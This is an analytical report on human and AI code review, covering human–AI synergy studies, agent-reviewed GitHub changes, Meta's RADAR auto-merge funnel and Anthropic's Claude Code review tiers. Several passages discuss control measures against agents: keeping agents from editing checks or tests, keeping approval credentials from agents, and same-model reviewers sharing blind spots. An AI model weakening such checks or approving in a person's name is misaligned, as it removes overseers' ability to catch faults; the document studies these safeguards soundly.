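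The average depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair scored 0.27 below the better of the two. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair scored 0.19 above. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes much routine filling-in that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

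Writing a fix is a creating task. Approving a change or sending it back is a deciding task, and so is keeping or dismissing each of a model's comments. Searching for bugs that nobody has flagged is somewhere in between, because the reviewer can write anything about any line. A ready-made list of comments can turn that open search into a series of keep-or-dismiss decisions. This may have happened to the developers who started from GPT-4's review.

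The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the pair scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone, but when the AI was better, the pair scored 0.54 below the AI alone. If code review follows this pattern, then as models overtake people at finding bugs, a reviewer with a model will do much better than a reviewer alone but worse than the model alone. That would not be enough to justify removing the reviewer, because the experiments measured only performance on a set task, not the other benefits of review. Tufano's developers were also an exception to the pattern, since they were slightly better than GPT-4 at finding the planted defects but gained nothing from it.

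Vaccaro and colleagues updated the analysis in October 2026 using experiments on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Besides the shortfall reported earlier, they found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind. The result is exploratory because they tested many features at once, and those features often occur together. Still, it suggests that instead of both reading everything in a code review, the model could look for known kinds of bug while the person considers whether the change does what the team wanted.

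*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical experiment, people did 30 trials in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers reported conditions in which people got this feedback. In those conditions, people working with the AI averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the human or the AI alone, compared with 0.17 below in the other conditions. When the AI also explained its answers, they averaged 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it.

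These comparisons are between different experiments, and none of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random. The average with feedback is also too uncertain to rule out zero. But the argument is plausible, and it is not encouraging for code review, where reviewers may learn months later or never that they approved a faulty change, and may never learn that a change they sent back was good. Tufano's developers also had no feedback, and they had at most two reviews to get used to a model's comments.

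### How often anyone reviews an agent's changes

On GitHub, models often write changes as well as comment on them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* used AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests labelled as written by an agent or a person. The study looked at project repositories with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity.

Agents wrote 33,596 of the changes in these repositories, and 61% of those have no recorded review. Many projects review very little, whoever writes the code, so the fairer comparison covers only repositories with both agent-written and human-written changes. AIDev's human-written changes are a sample chosen to resemble the agent-written ones, and the study removed 1,044 that agents turned out to have written.

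| Recorded review | Agent-written, all popular repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By agents and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Number of changes | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared repositories, agent-written changes went unreviewed slightly less often than human-written ones. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written changes and 30.8% of human-written ones, so these figures don't show that people in these projects neglect agents' work in particular. About 70% of all changes have no recorded human participation in review. The difference is that when people do review an agent's change, another agent has usually reviewed it too.

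The study counts only reviews that leave comments, so it misses any maintainer who reads a change and approves it without commenting. It also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and agents may get the simpler ones.

### Judging the code and steering the agent

A person can comment on an agent's change without judging it. For example, someone who sees a failed check can write "@coderabbit fix lint failure" to have an agent fix a formatting complaint, without opening the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* calls such instructions to an agent steering. It puts messages to other automated tools, such as a command to rerun the tests, in a separate category and counts all other comments by people as human review. In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were steering, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human-written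 ones.

People left 66 comments per hundred agent-written changes and 79 per hundred human-written ones, a gap of about 17%. Excluding steering and messages to tools, the figures are 43 and 74, a gap of about 42%. Counting every human comment would therefore suggest, misleadingly, that the two kinds of change got similar attention.

Even the smaller counts overstate how much people judged the code. The human review category includes "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), because the study could not reliably separate such remarks from criticism. Some steering does depend on judgement, since a reviewer who tells an agent to handle an empty list has probably read the code and found a bug. But it is often unclear from the wording alone whether the person found the problem or passed on one that another tool had reported.

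*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that people exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments when they review AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or just more instructions to the agent.

Another measure of reviewers' attention is the number of comments per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applied this measure to open-source projects in AI research and development. About 80% of changes without signs of AI had a formal review by a person other than the author, a share that stayed steady from early 2024. The share for changes that used AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level on changes without signs of AI and to 36% on changes that used it. A steady review rate can therefore hide a decline in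 how much reviewers comment on the code. Part of that decline may be harmless, if models now flag the minor issues that people used to flag or if changes contain more routine code.

It is also hard to tell from GitHub whether people treat a change differently because an agent wrote it, since agents and people write different changes. Two experiments kept the code the same and varied only the label:

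- *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of reviewers as they read human-written code with planted faults, parts of which carried a false label saying that a model had generated them. Reviewers gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it.
- *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) had each participant review four pieces of code and randomly varied the stated seniority of the author and whether the author had used AI. Seniority biased the ratings, but the AI label did not.

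Neither experiment suggests that people review less carefully when told that AI was involved. If they do read agents' changes less closely at work, the number and size of the changes are a more likely reason than the AI label.

### When agents review agents

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written changes on public GitHub between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. An AI had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of AI-reviewed changes grew from about a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

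*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that agents had reviewed 35% of agent-written changes. That study covered only popular repositories, which are probably more likely to have a review tool. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also count a review only if it carries a recognisable signature of an AI product, so they miss some AI reviews.

Most of the AI reviews came from the product that had written the code. Of the changes with an AI review, 208,145 had one from the same product and 45,269 had one from a different product (some had both). In 80% of the same-product cases, GitHub's Copilot reviewed its own changes. A model may miss in review the mistakes it made when writing the code. In the experiment on Claude Code, people added little to the classifier because they tended to miss the same commands it did, and the mistakes of two copies of one model could overlap even more.

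Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cannot test this, because they did not know which changes had defects. They also could not tell from a product's name which model it was running, so two products may share a model and one product may use several. Three of the four products they compared left more comments, on average, on their own changes than on other products' changes. This is some evidence that products do not simply approve their own changes, but the number of comments is no better a measure of scrutiny for agents than for human reviewers. They propose planting known defects and comparing how many are caught by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated model.

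The dataset contains only reviews by AI, so it also can't show whether a person reviewed the same change. A person may have carefully reviewed a change that AI both wrote and reviewed.

### What engineers say about their own organisations

Findings from public repositories may not apply well to companies, where colleagues know each other and someone is responsible for the system. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers worry that they cannot keep up with reviews, or that the agent that wrote their code is a poor judge of it.

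In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisations apply guidelines inconsistently, and a further 42% said each team decides for itself.

In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so most of the 47% that use agents as reviewers must use people too. But manual review can be shallow, as 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

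Most survey respondents say that people check what the models tell them. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. In *Level Up!*, 89% of the developers who answered a question about AI comments said that they check whether the comments are valid. This checking protects against false alarms but not against bugs that the tool failed to flag, which are the ones that the developers in Tufano's study missed.

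The survey also shows that organisations do little to find out whether their reviews work. Only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said that theirs track how much text their models process. Reviewers and their managers need a record of missed defects to learn when to trust a model, and Berger and colleagues consider this kind of feedback important.

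### What reviewers say they need

In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues from Lund University and the programming-software company JetBrains found a similar problem when they asked developers to design a better tool. In a first workshop, 17 practitioners wrote down what made it hard to review a model's changes to several files, grouped the problems and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes.

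A colleague can explain what they intended and say which part they were unsure of, and a reviewer learns over time what that colleague is good at. A model's output shows the same confidence in every line. A reviewer who can't tell the risky lines from the safe ones has to read them all with equal care or skim them all. Such a reviewer lacks what Gullstrand Heander and colleagues call trust calibration, the ability to spend effort on each part of a change in proportion to its risk.

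Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a remedy, and the researchers turned the sketches into a prototype with three levels of detail:

1. An overview shows how the change fits into the system, with diagrams and a model's account of why it made its choices.
2. A view of each file marks risky files and lines, treating code that has rarely changed in the project's history as riskier. A second model, called the judge, gives red, yellow or green lights for possible bugs and security problems.
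3. A detailed view splits the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that work by themselves, so that the reviewer can approve one and question another.

The researchers then showed developers a video of the prototype and received 97 responses, but discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. The remaining 43 developers rated the chunks highest, and 63% expected such a tool to make reviewing less work. About a third of the 43 had taken part in the workshops, and none had used the prototype on real code. The study is therefore good evidence of what reviewers want, but not of whether the tool would help them catch more bugs.

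The chunks are the safest of these ideas because they make a change easier to read without suggesting a conclusion to the reviewer. A model's account of its own choices is riskier, since the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews already took an agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done. If reviewers search mainly where a model has commented, as Tufano and colleagues found, they will also search mainly where the judge has shown a red light, and will be less likely to notice a bug under a green one. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's verdicts are also a model's output, and say that the tool should present them as uncertain. Hiding the lights until the reviewer has read the code once might be a better safeguard, but nobody has tested either approach.

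Reviewers can also get evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent, with 1 being the most. Running or otherwise trying out the code had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones. Several of the developers who watched the JetBrains video wanted the judge's view to include live test coverage, which shows which lines the tests run.

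## Meta: merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

Meta has built a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) that sorts code changes by risk, which would help reviewers who can't tell risky changes from safe ones. It also merges, without a human reviewer, many of the changes it rates as safe. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR works and reports its results, but gives the safety results only as ratios. The researchers work at Meta, which has not released the underlying data.

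### More code than people can review

As recently as 2022, Meta had a rule that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" (Meta, 2022). In early 2021, the median change waited a few hours for review, though the slowest quarter could wait up to a day longer. Meta wanted faster reviews but worried that reviewers would start approving changes without reading them, so it also tracked "eyeball time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change.

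Agents then increased the amount of code developers produced. Over the year before the RADAR study, the average number of significant lines of code in a change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month grew by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer to agents. If the two averages cover the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues do not report by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

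Eyeball time is no safeguard for a change that nobody looks at, so RADAR has to rely on other checks.

### The filters

RADAR is a series of filters, and a change that fails one of them goes to a human reviewer. The first step is to sort changes by author, because the later filters differ for people and for three kinds of automated source:

- A deterministic codemod makes the same mechanical edit in many places, like Google's tools for large-scale changes. People approve the codemod once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the model reviewer.
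- An AI codemod does a similar job, but a language model writes each edit. The edits can vary, so RADAR checks every one.
- RACER is Meta's agent for routine maintenance, such as deleting unused code. It follows runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of job. At the time of the study it merged about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

RADAR then applies its eligibility rules. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that already requires extra reviews. A change written by a person is eligible only if the author has a suitable role and belongs to an on-call rotation, a group that takes turns dealing with failures. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The change can't be a draft or have already been rejected by a reviewer, and it can't contain certain phrases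 or touch certain files.

Over the previous 60 days, a RACER runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and merged a minimum number of changes. Meta also sets a daily limit on merged changes for each runbook, ranging from 10 to 2,000, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that the agent can't alter tests unsupervised.

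A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more changes, but Adams and colleagues do not give the minimum number required. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the incident rate for ordinary changes at about two in a thousand. At that rate, a runbook would have an 82% chance of getting through 100 changes without an incident, and it would take about 1,500 changes to bring that chance down to 5%. The cap on daily changes matters because a runbook with wrong instructions may repeat the same mistake in every change it makes, which at the highest cap could mean 2,000 faulty changes in a day.

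### The Diff Risk Score

A change that meets the eligibility rules then needs a low enough Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta built the version that uses a language model. Meta labelled past changes 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if not, then trained the model to predict the label from a change's title, test plan and code. The score for a new change is the probability the model gives to label 1.

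RADAR uses a change's rank on this score. A threshold of P5 lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk, P20 lets through the safest fifth and P50 the safest half, so a higher number means a looser rule. The usual thresholds are:

| Source of the change | Risk threshold | Model reviewer | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | None |
| AI codemod | P20 | Yes | None, but a person can object before the merge |
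| RACER runbook | P20, or P50 for approved runbooks with strong records | Yes | None, but a person can object before the merge |
| Person | P5 | Yes | After the merge, or none |

Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds. One has loosened its threshold for automated changes so far that the score hardly matters, and relies on the model reviewer instead.

A percentile threshold fixes the share of changes that can pass, however risky they are. If agents made all of Meta's code twice as likely to fail, half of the changes would still pass at P50 once Meta recalculated the percentiles.

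Meta first used risk scores to relax its code freezes, periods such as the Christmas shopping season when engineers may not merge most changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier statistical model held back only 16% of changes in the winter 2023 freeze. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and outages fell by 52%. Other things may have changed between the two winters, but the result helps explain why Meta came to trust the scores. By August 2025, Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for its risk tools, which include flagging changes that need more human attention during a freeze and helping RADAR identify changes that need no human attention.

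### The model reviewer and the delay

The model reviewer, a language model, reads the code and classifies each edit as a safe or risky type. Safe types include deleting unused code, changing formatting and adding tests. Signs of risk include bugs, security holes and large changes to the code's structure. RADAR accepts a change only if the reviewer classifies every edit as a safe type, finds no sign of risk, and gives a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes with a score of 8 are faulty, so the cut-off is less precise than it sounds.

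The change must also pass automated checks, including tests. An approved change from an AI codemod or a runbook then waits for a set time. It takes effect unless someone rejects it during that time, so it is no longer a recommendation.

In an invented example, a runbook for deleting unused code proposes removing the function "format_address". The runbook has merged 4,000 changes in 60 days without an incident, Meta has approved it for the looser threshold, and it has not reached its daily cap. The change ranks at the 31st percentile for risk, so it passes at P50. The model reviewer classifies it as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of 9. The tests pass, and RADAR merges the change after six hours.

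The deletion could still be a mistake. For example, a monthly job that no test covers might build the name "format_address" from pieces of text, so a search for the name would find nothing. An engineer who knew this could object during the six hours, but would first have to spot the change among hundreds of others. An established runbook can make this deletion without a human reviewer, but the same deletion written by hand, even by an experienced engineer, would have failed the P5 threshold and gone to human review.

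### Reviewing later and not reviewing at all

For changes that people write, RADAR has two levels of approval. A change that passes the filters above is "verified", which means its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues do not list, to decide whether to waive the later review as well. In either case, the author can still wait for a human reviewer.

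A later review may come too late to prevent an incident, but it still spreads knowledge of the code, which doesn't happen if nobody reviews the change. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this loss but write, based on a network analysis, that the trade-off has been favourable so far because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review. They give no figures from that analysis. Their safety results combine changes that people reviewed later with changes that nobody reviewed, so readers cannot compare the two groups.

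### What Meta reports

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the study and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 in a day. Liu and colleagues put Meta's total at tens of thousands of changes a day, so RADAR handles a substantial part of the company's work. The changes RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

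Both rates are shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not merge. Some of those went to human reviewers. Others may never have been merged, and an unmerged change can't cause an incident. In the worst case, all the incidents and reverts came from changes RADAR merged. The incident rate for those changes would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes instead of 1/50, and their revert rate would be slightly over half instead of a third.

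Meta loosened one of its thresholds from P25 to P50, and RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser rule let more changes through without making them less safe. That may be true, but they do not give the approval rate under the old threshold, and their revert and incident rates cover the whole period. To support the conclusion, they would need to compare the months before and after the threshold changed.

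The study reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review, which can't be right because a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* takes the figure to mean 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%.

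The time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. This is a surprisingly small reduction for a system that can do without a reviewer, and the study does not explain it. The delay before automated changes merge and the changes that RADAR passed on to people may be part of the reason. People would probably also have reviewed many of the automated changes faster than average, since they tend to be simple.

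### Would the changes have been safe anyway?

RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so their incident rate should be lower than that of other changes even if the same people reviewed both groups equally well.

Adams and colleagues explain the Diff Risk Score with an example that shows how large this effect can be. In it, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 200 of 100,000 changes cause incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes include 120 of them, a rate of 1.2%, or 6 times the average. The other 90,000 include 80, a rate of 0.09%, or 0.44 times the average. The flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely as the others to cause an incident, even before anyone treats the two groups differently.

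Abreu and colleagues tested their models on about 181,000 past changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. The table shows the same calculation using the measured figures for their best model.

| | Share of all incidents in the riskier group | Riskier group's rate, relative to average | Safer group's rate, relative to average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, riskiest 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 0.44 | 13.5 |
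| Measured, riskiest 10% | 42.3% | 4.2 | 0.64 | 6.6 |
| Measured, riskiest 50% | 88.5% | 1.8 | 0.23 | 7.7 |

The last row is the most useful for judging RADAR because P50 also divides changes into a safer and a riskier half. If RADAR merged the whole safer half and people reviewed the rest, RADAR's changes would cause incidents about an eighth as often. If RADAR merged only a small random part of the safer half, the remaining changes would be close to average, and RADAR's would cause incidents about a quarter as often. These changes date from 2023, when Meta required human review of every change, so replacing human reviewers can't explain the difference in incident rates.

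A ratio between 4 and 8 is well short of 50, but the score is only one of RADAR's filters, and many changes face the stricter P5 or P20 threshold. The eligibility rules also remove code where mistakes are especially harmful, and the model reviewer accepts mainly routine edits such as formatting. Together, these restrictions could plausibly account for the rest of the gap. Some of the credit would still belong to the model reviewer, since rejecting faulty changes is a reviewer's job. The ratio of 50 can't be used to separate the effect of good reviewing from that of easy material, so it is no evidence that RADAR reviews code as well as a person would.

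However, Meta doesn't need RADAR to be as good as a person. If other changes cause incidents at a rate of two in a thousand, the rate for RADAR's changes is a fiftieth of that, or one in 25,000. Under the cost rule given earlier, it is worth paying someone to look for errors that rare only if they are extremely expensive, whatever the reason for their rarity. The low rate itself is therefore a better argument for RADAR than the comparison with human-reviewed changes.

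It would be even more useful to know how many of the incidents a person would have prevented, but the only evidence is in a footnote. According to the footnote, experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. The finding is more impressive because people who know how something went wrong tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. But the experts were judging a system in use at Meta, and the footnote does not include their method.

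There were also probably few incidents to judge. At one incident per 25,000 changes, the 535,290 changes would have caused about 21. Even if human reviewers could have caught 13% of such incidents, there would be a 5% chance that they could have caught none of the 21.

### What a fair test would need

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the obvious test, which is to send a random half of the changes that RADAR would merge to human reviewers. They write that unmeasured differences could affect their results, that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted as RADAR spread, and that other policies changed at the same time as the threshold. They also warn that incidents and reverts do not capture all harm. Engineers may fix a fault before it becomes an incident, and they revert some changes only as a precaution. None of the measures shows whether the code remains easy to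 maintain. They still conclude in the abstract that such automation can ease the bottleneck "without compromising production safety", which is more than the study can establish.

A randomized trial that counted incidents would need nearly 600,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate, from one incident per 25,000 changes to two. People would have to review every change in one of the groups. Reverts are more common, so a trial that counted them could be much smaller. Meta could also plant faulty changes among the eligible ones and count how many RADAR and a human reviewer each catch.

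For high-risk changes, Meta has tested adding a reviewer in a randomized trial. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and gave about half of them an additional, recommended reviewer. Change authors who tried to merge without addressing the risk warning had to give a reason. In the group with the additional reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes and reviewers left 6% more comments. Almost 10% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold, while the time from publishing to merging rose by less than half a percent.

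This is good evidence that an extra reviewer changes how people behave, but the trial did not measure incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues note that a model produced the lower risk scores. The model reads the author's test plan as well as the code, and Meta's tool recommends a fuller plan when a change is risky. Some scores may therefore have fallen without the code becoming safer.

Reviewers of high-risk changes also face many false alarms. In Abreu and colleagues' test, fewer than one in a hundred of the riskiest 5% of changes had caused an incident. Liu and colleagues tried to make the warnings more useful by highlighting the two blocks of code that the model had given most weight. These blocks contained the lines responsible in 54% of the changes that had caused outages, so a reviewer who read only the highlighted code would have missed the cause in nearly half.

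RADAR is supposed to free people to concentrate on risky changes, but Adams and colleagues do not report whether reviewers now spend more time on them or catch more faults. Engineers may have used the saved hours to write more code.

### Trusting the author

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, has adopted a version of RADAR. In May 2026, PyTorch (2026) planned to limit automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned, because RADAR is "predicated on trust of the author". Every author inside Meta is an employee or a tool the company has vetted, but anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, including someone who has studied the filters and made a harmful change look routine.

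InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch had put the system, called GreenLight, into use for its own maintainers by November. OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar arrangements in which people still review the riskier changes. PyTorch's norms for ordinary AI-written code require the author to read every line an agent has written. If maintainers follow this rule, one person has still read each change that GreenLight approves, but there may be no second person to check that they did.

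## Anthropic's Claude Code team: human approval scaled to risk

Anthropic's Claude Code team wants most of its changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author of the change. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. As recently as March 2026, Anthropic told customers that approving a change was a job for people.

### From comments to approvals

Anthropic launched its Code Review product on March 9, 2026. Its engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and reviewers skimmed many changes instead of reading them properly. Code Review sends several agents to look for bugs in a change, filters out false alarms and posts the remaining findings as comments. It does not approve changes, because approval is "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026).

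The share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. The 54% figure presumably includes the tool's own comments, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool caught or missed. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored some bad comments without marking them.

Code Review reported findings in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Small changes can still do serious damage. In one case, a one-line change to a live service looked routine, but Code Review flagged that it would break authentication. The engineer fixed it before the merge and later said they would have missed the problem.

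In Anthropic's monorepo, a repository shared by many projects, merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Claude Code, which has its own repository, was under similar pressure. At the launch price of $15 to $25 per review, a customer with 30,000 changes a day would pay $450,000 to $750,000 a day for Code Review, so even model review has to be rationed at that scale. Customers can now choose between quick, standard and deep reviews.

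In October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) described a process in which a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. On November 23, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a product that combines Code Review with two new agents. PR Steward repairs failed checks and responds to comments, but is designed not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can approve changes by itself if a policy written by the customer's team allows it, although Anthropic had called approval a human decision less than nine months earlier.

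Anthropic is more cautious in some of its advice. It recommends that most customers run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode before requiring its approval for merging (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). In training material for customers, it recommends requiring approval from a code owner and ensuring that every code owner is a person. A minimum number of approvals is not enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval toward it. Anthropic also advises keeping the owners' credentials away from agents, which could otherwise approve changes in a person's name.

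### The path of a change

A typical change to Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which is a program that flags suspicious code. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote it.
2. Once the pull request is open, automated checks test the code on several platforms and confirm that it builds. A failure blocks the merge.
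3. Claude agents hunt for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. The findings that survive appear on the pull request in order of severity.
4. Claude makes a separate pass for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. The classifier sets the number of people who must approve.
6. A merge queue runs the checks again on the latest version of the code with the change applied. This catches changes that work separately but not together, as when one renames a function that another has just started to use.
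7. Anthropic's employees use the new version first. The change sits behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release.
8. Users on the "latest" release channel get the change before those on the "stable" channel.
9. The author and the on-call engineer watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, fix the fault with another change or revert.

The team's process blocks a merge until someone has dealt with the model reviewers' findings. This is stricter than the default for customers. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the product's findings neither approve nor block a change.

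Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, however the classifier rates the change. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The choice makes sense because reverting a billing change doesn't refund the customers it overcharged, a broken auto-updater may be unable to deliver the fix, and an agent that could edit the checks could weaken the ones meant to stop it. For a similar reason, the "/ship" command in Claude Code doesn't commit changes to files that set rules for Claude or configure GitHub, so the developer has to commit them by hand (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*).

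For everything else, the tier depends on how the classifier rates the change. Documentation can merge with no human approval, while high-risk changes need two approvals, according to the anonymous blogger claudenews (2026) in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*. In an earlier post, *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, claudenews (2026) objects that the team ignores who wrote the change when setting the tier, although an author's history and knowledge of the code usually matter. Meta's funnel considers the author's role and, for automated changes, the source's record. The blogger also worries about small changes to fragile old code, whose risk a classifier could easily underrate. The line that would have broken authentication shows that this danger is real, but human approval might not have helped, since the engineer would have missed the fault that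 Code Review caught.

Anthropic also uses Claude's risk ratings to determine who approves new projects. Each project's design goes through a security review. According to Anthropic's account of its security practices, once the company was confident that Claude assessed risk accurately, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch as low-risk.

### When every reviewer is Claude

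Wang and colleagues describe the process as a series of layers that each catch some problems and miss others. Paddo, a developer who reviews code with several companies' models, objects that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude, so they may miss the same problems.

Voting helps less when agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents vote on a real bug and each has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing it. The majority dismisses the bug 2.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second and third votes add nothing. Voting mainly removes false alarms, and it can't recover a bug that none of the hunting agents reported.

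Paddo has some evidence that a second review by another company's model helps. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. They found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real after checking in 45 of these reviews, and a serious one in 29. One bug made the software count a refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

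These figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Developers had altered some of the code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were not in the code Claude reviewed. Paddo also gives no figures for a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs just because it was another attempt. In separate coding trials, though, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time, so at least some of Claude's mistakes don't go away with repetition.

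Automated tests and internal use give the team checks that don't depend on Claude's opinion of the code. But Claude may also write the tests, and the misunderstanding that caused a bug can lead it to write a test that expects the bug. A person who approves the change can apply knowledge from outside the model, but only if they review the change closely enough.

Agents that review each other's work can also get stuck. One of the team's changes went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that already existed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic had presented Code Review's attention to existing code as a strength, citing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, where it found an old bug in nearby code that kept wiping a store of encryption keys. Such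 finds are valuable, but a reviewer that keeps looking for them may never finish reviewing the change. The team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The team also tests its reviewer against past failures. Every incident becomes a test case, and the team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the score. Paddo counts this among the strengths of Anthropic's process, and the score comes close to measuring the catch rate in the cost rule given earlier. The tests can only include faults that somebody eventually noticed, so a blind spot that has never led to a known incident won't lower the score.

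### One person, who may be the author

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved and with no increase in reverts or incidents. To measure the human time it uses, it tracks three things:

- the number of human approvals per change, both the median and the 95th percentile, which shows whether a minority of changes still need many approvals;
- the number of comments that people write;
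- how long a change waits for a person.

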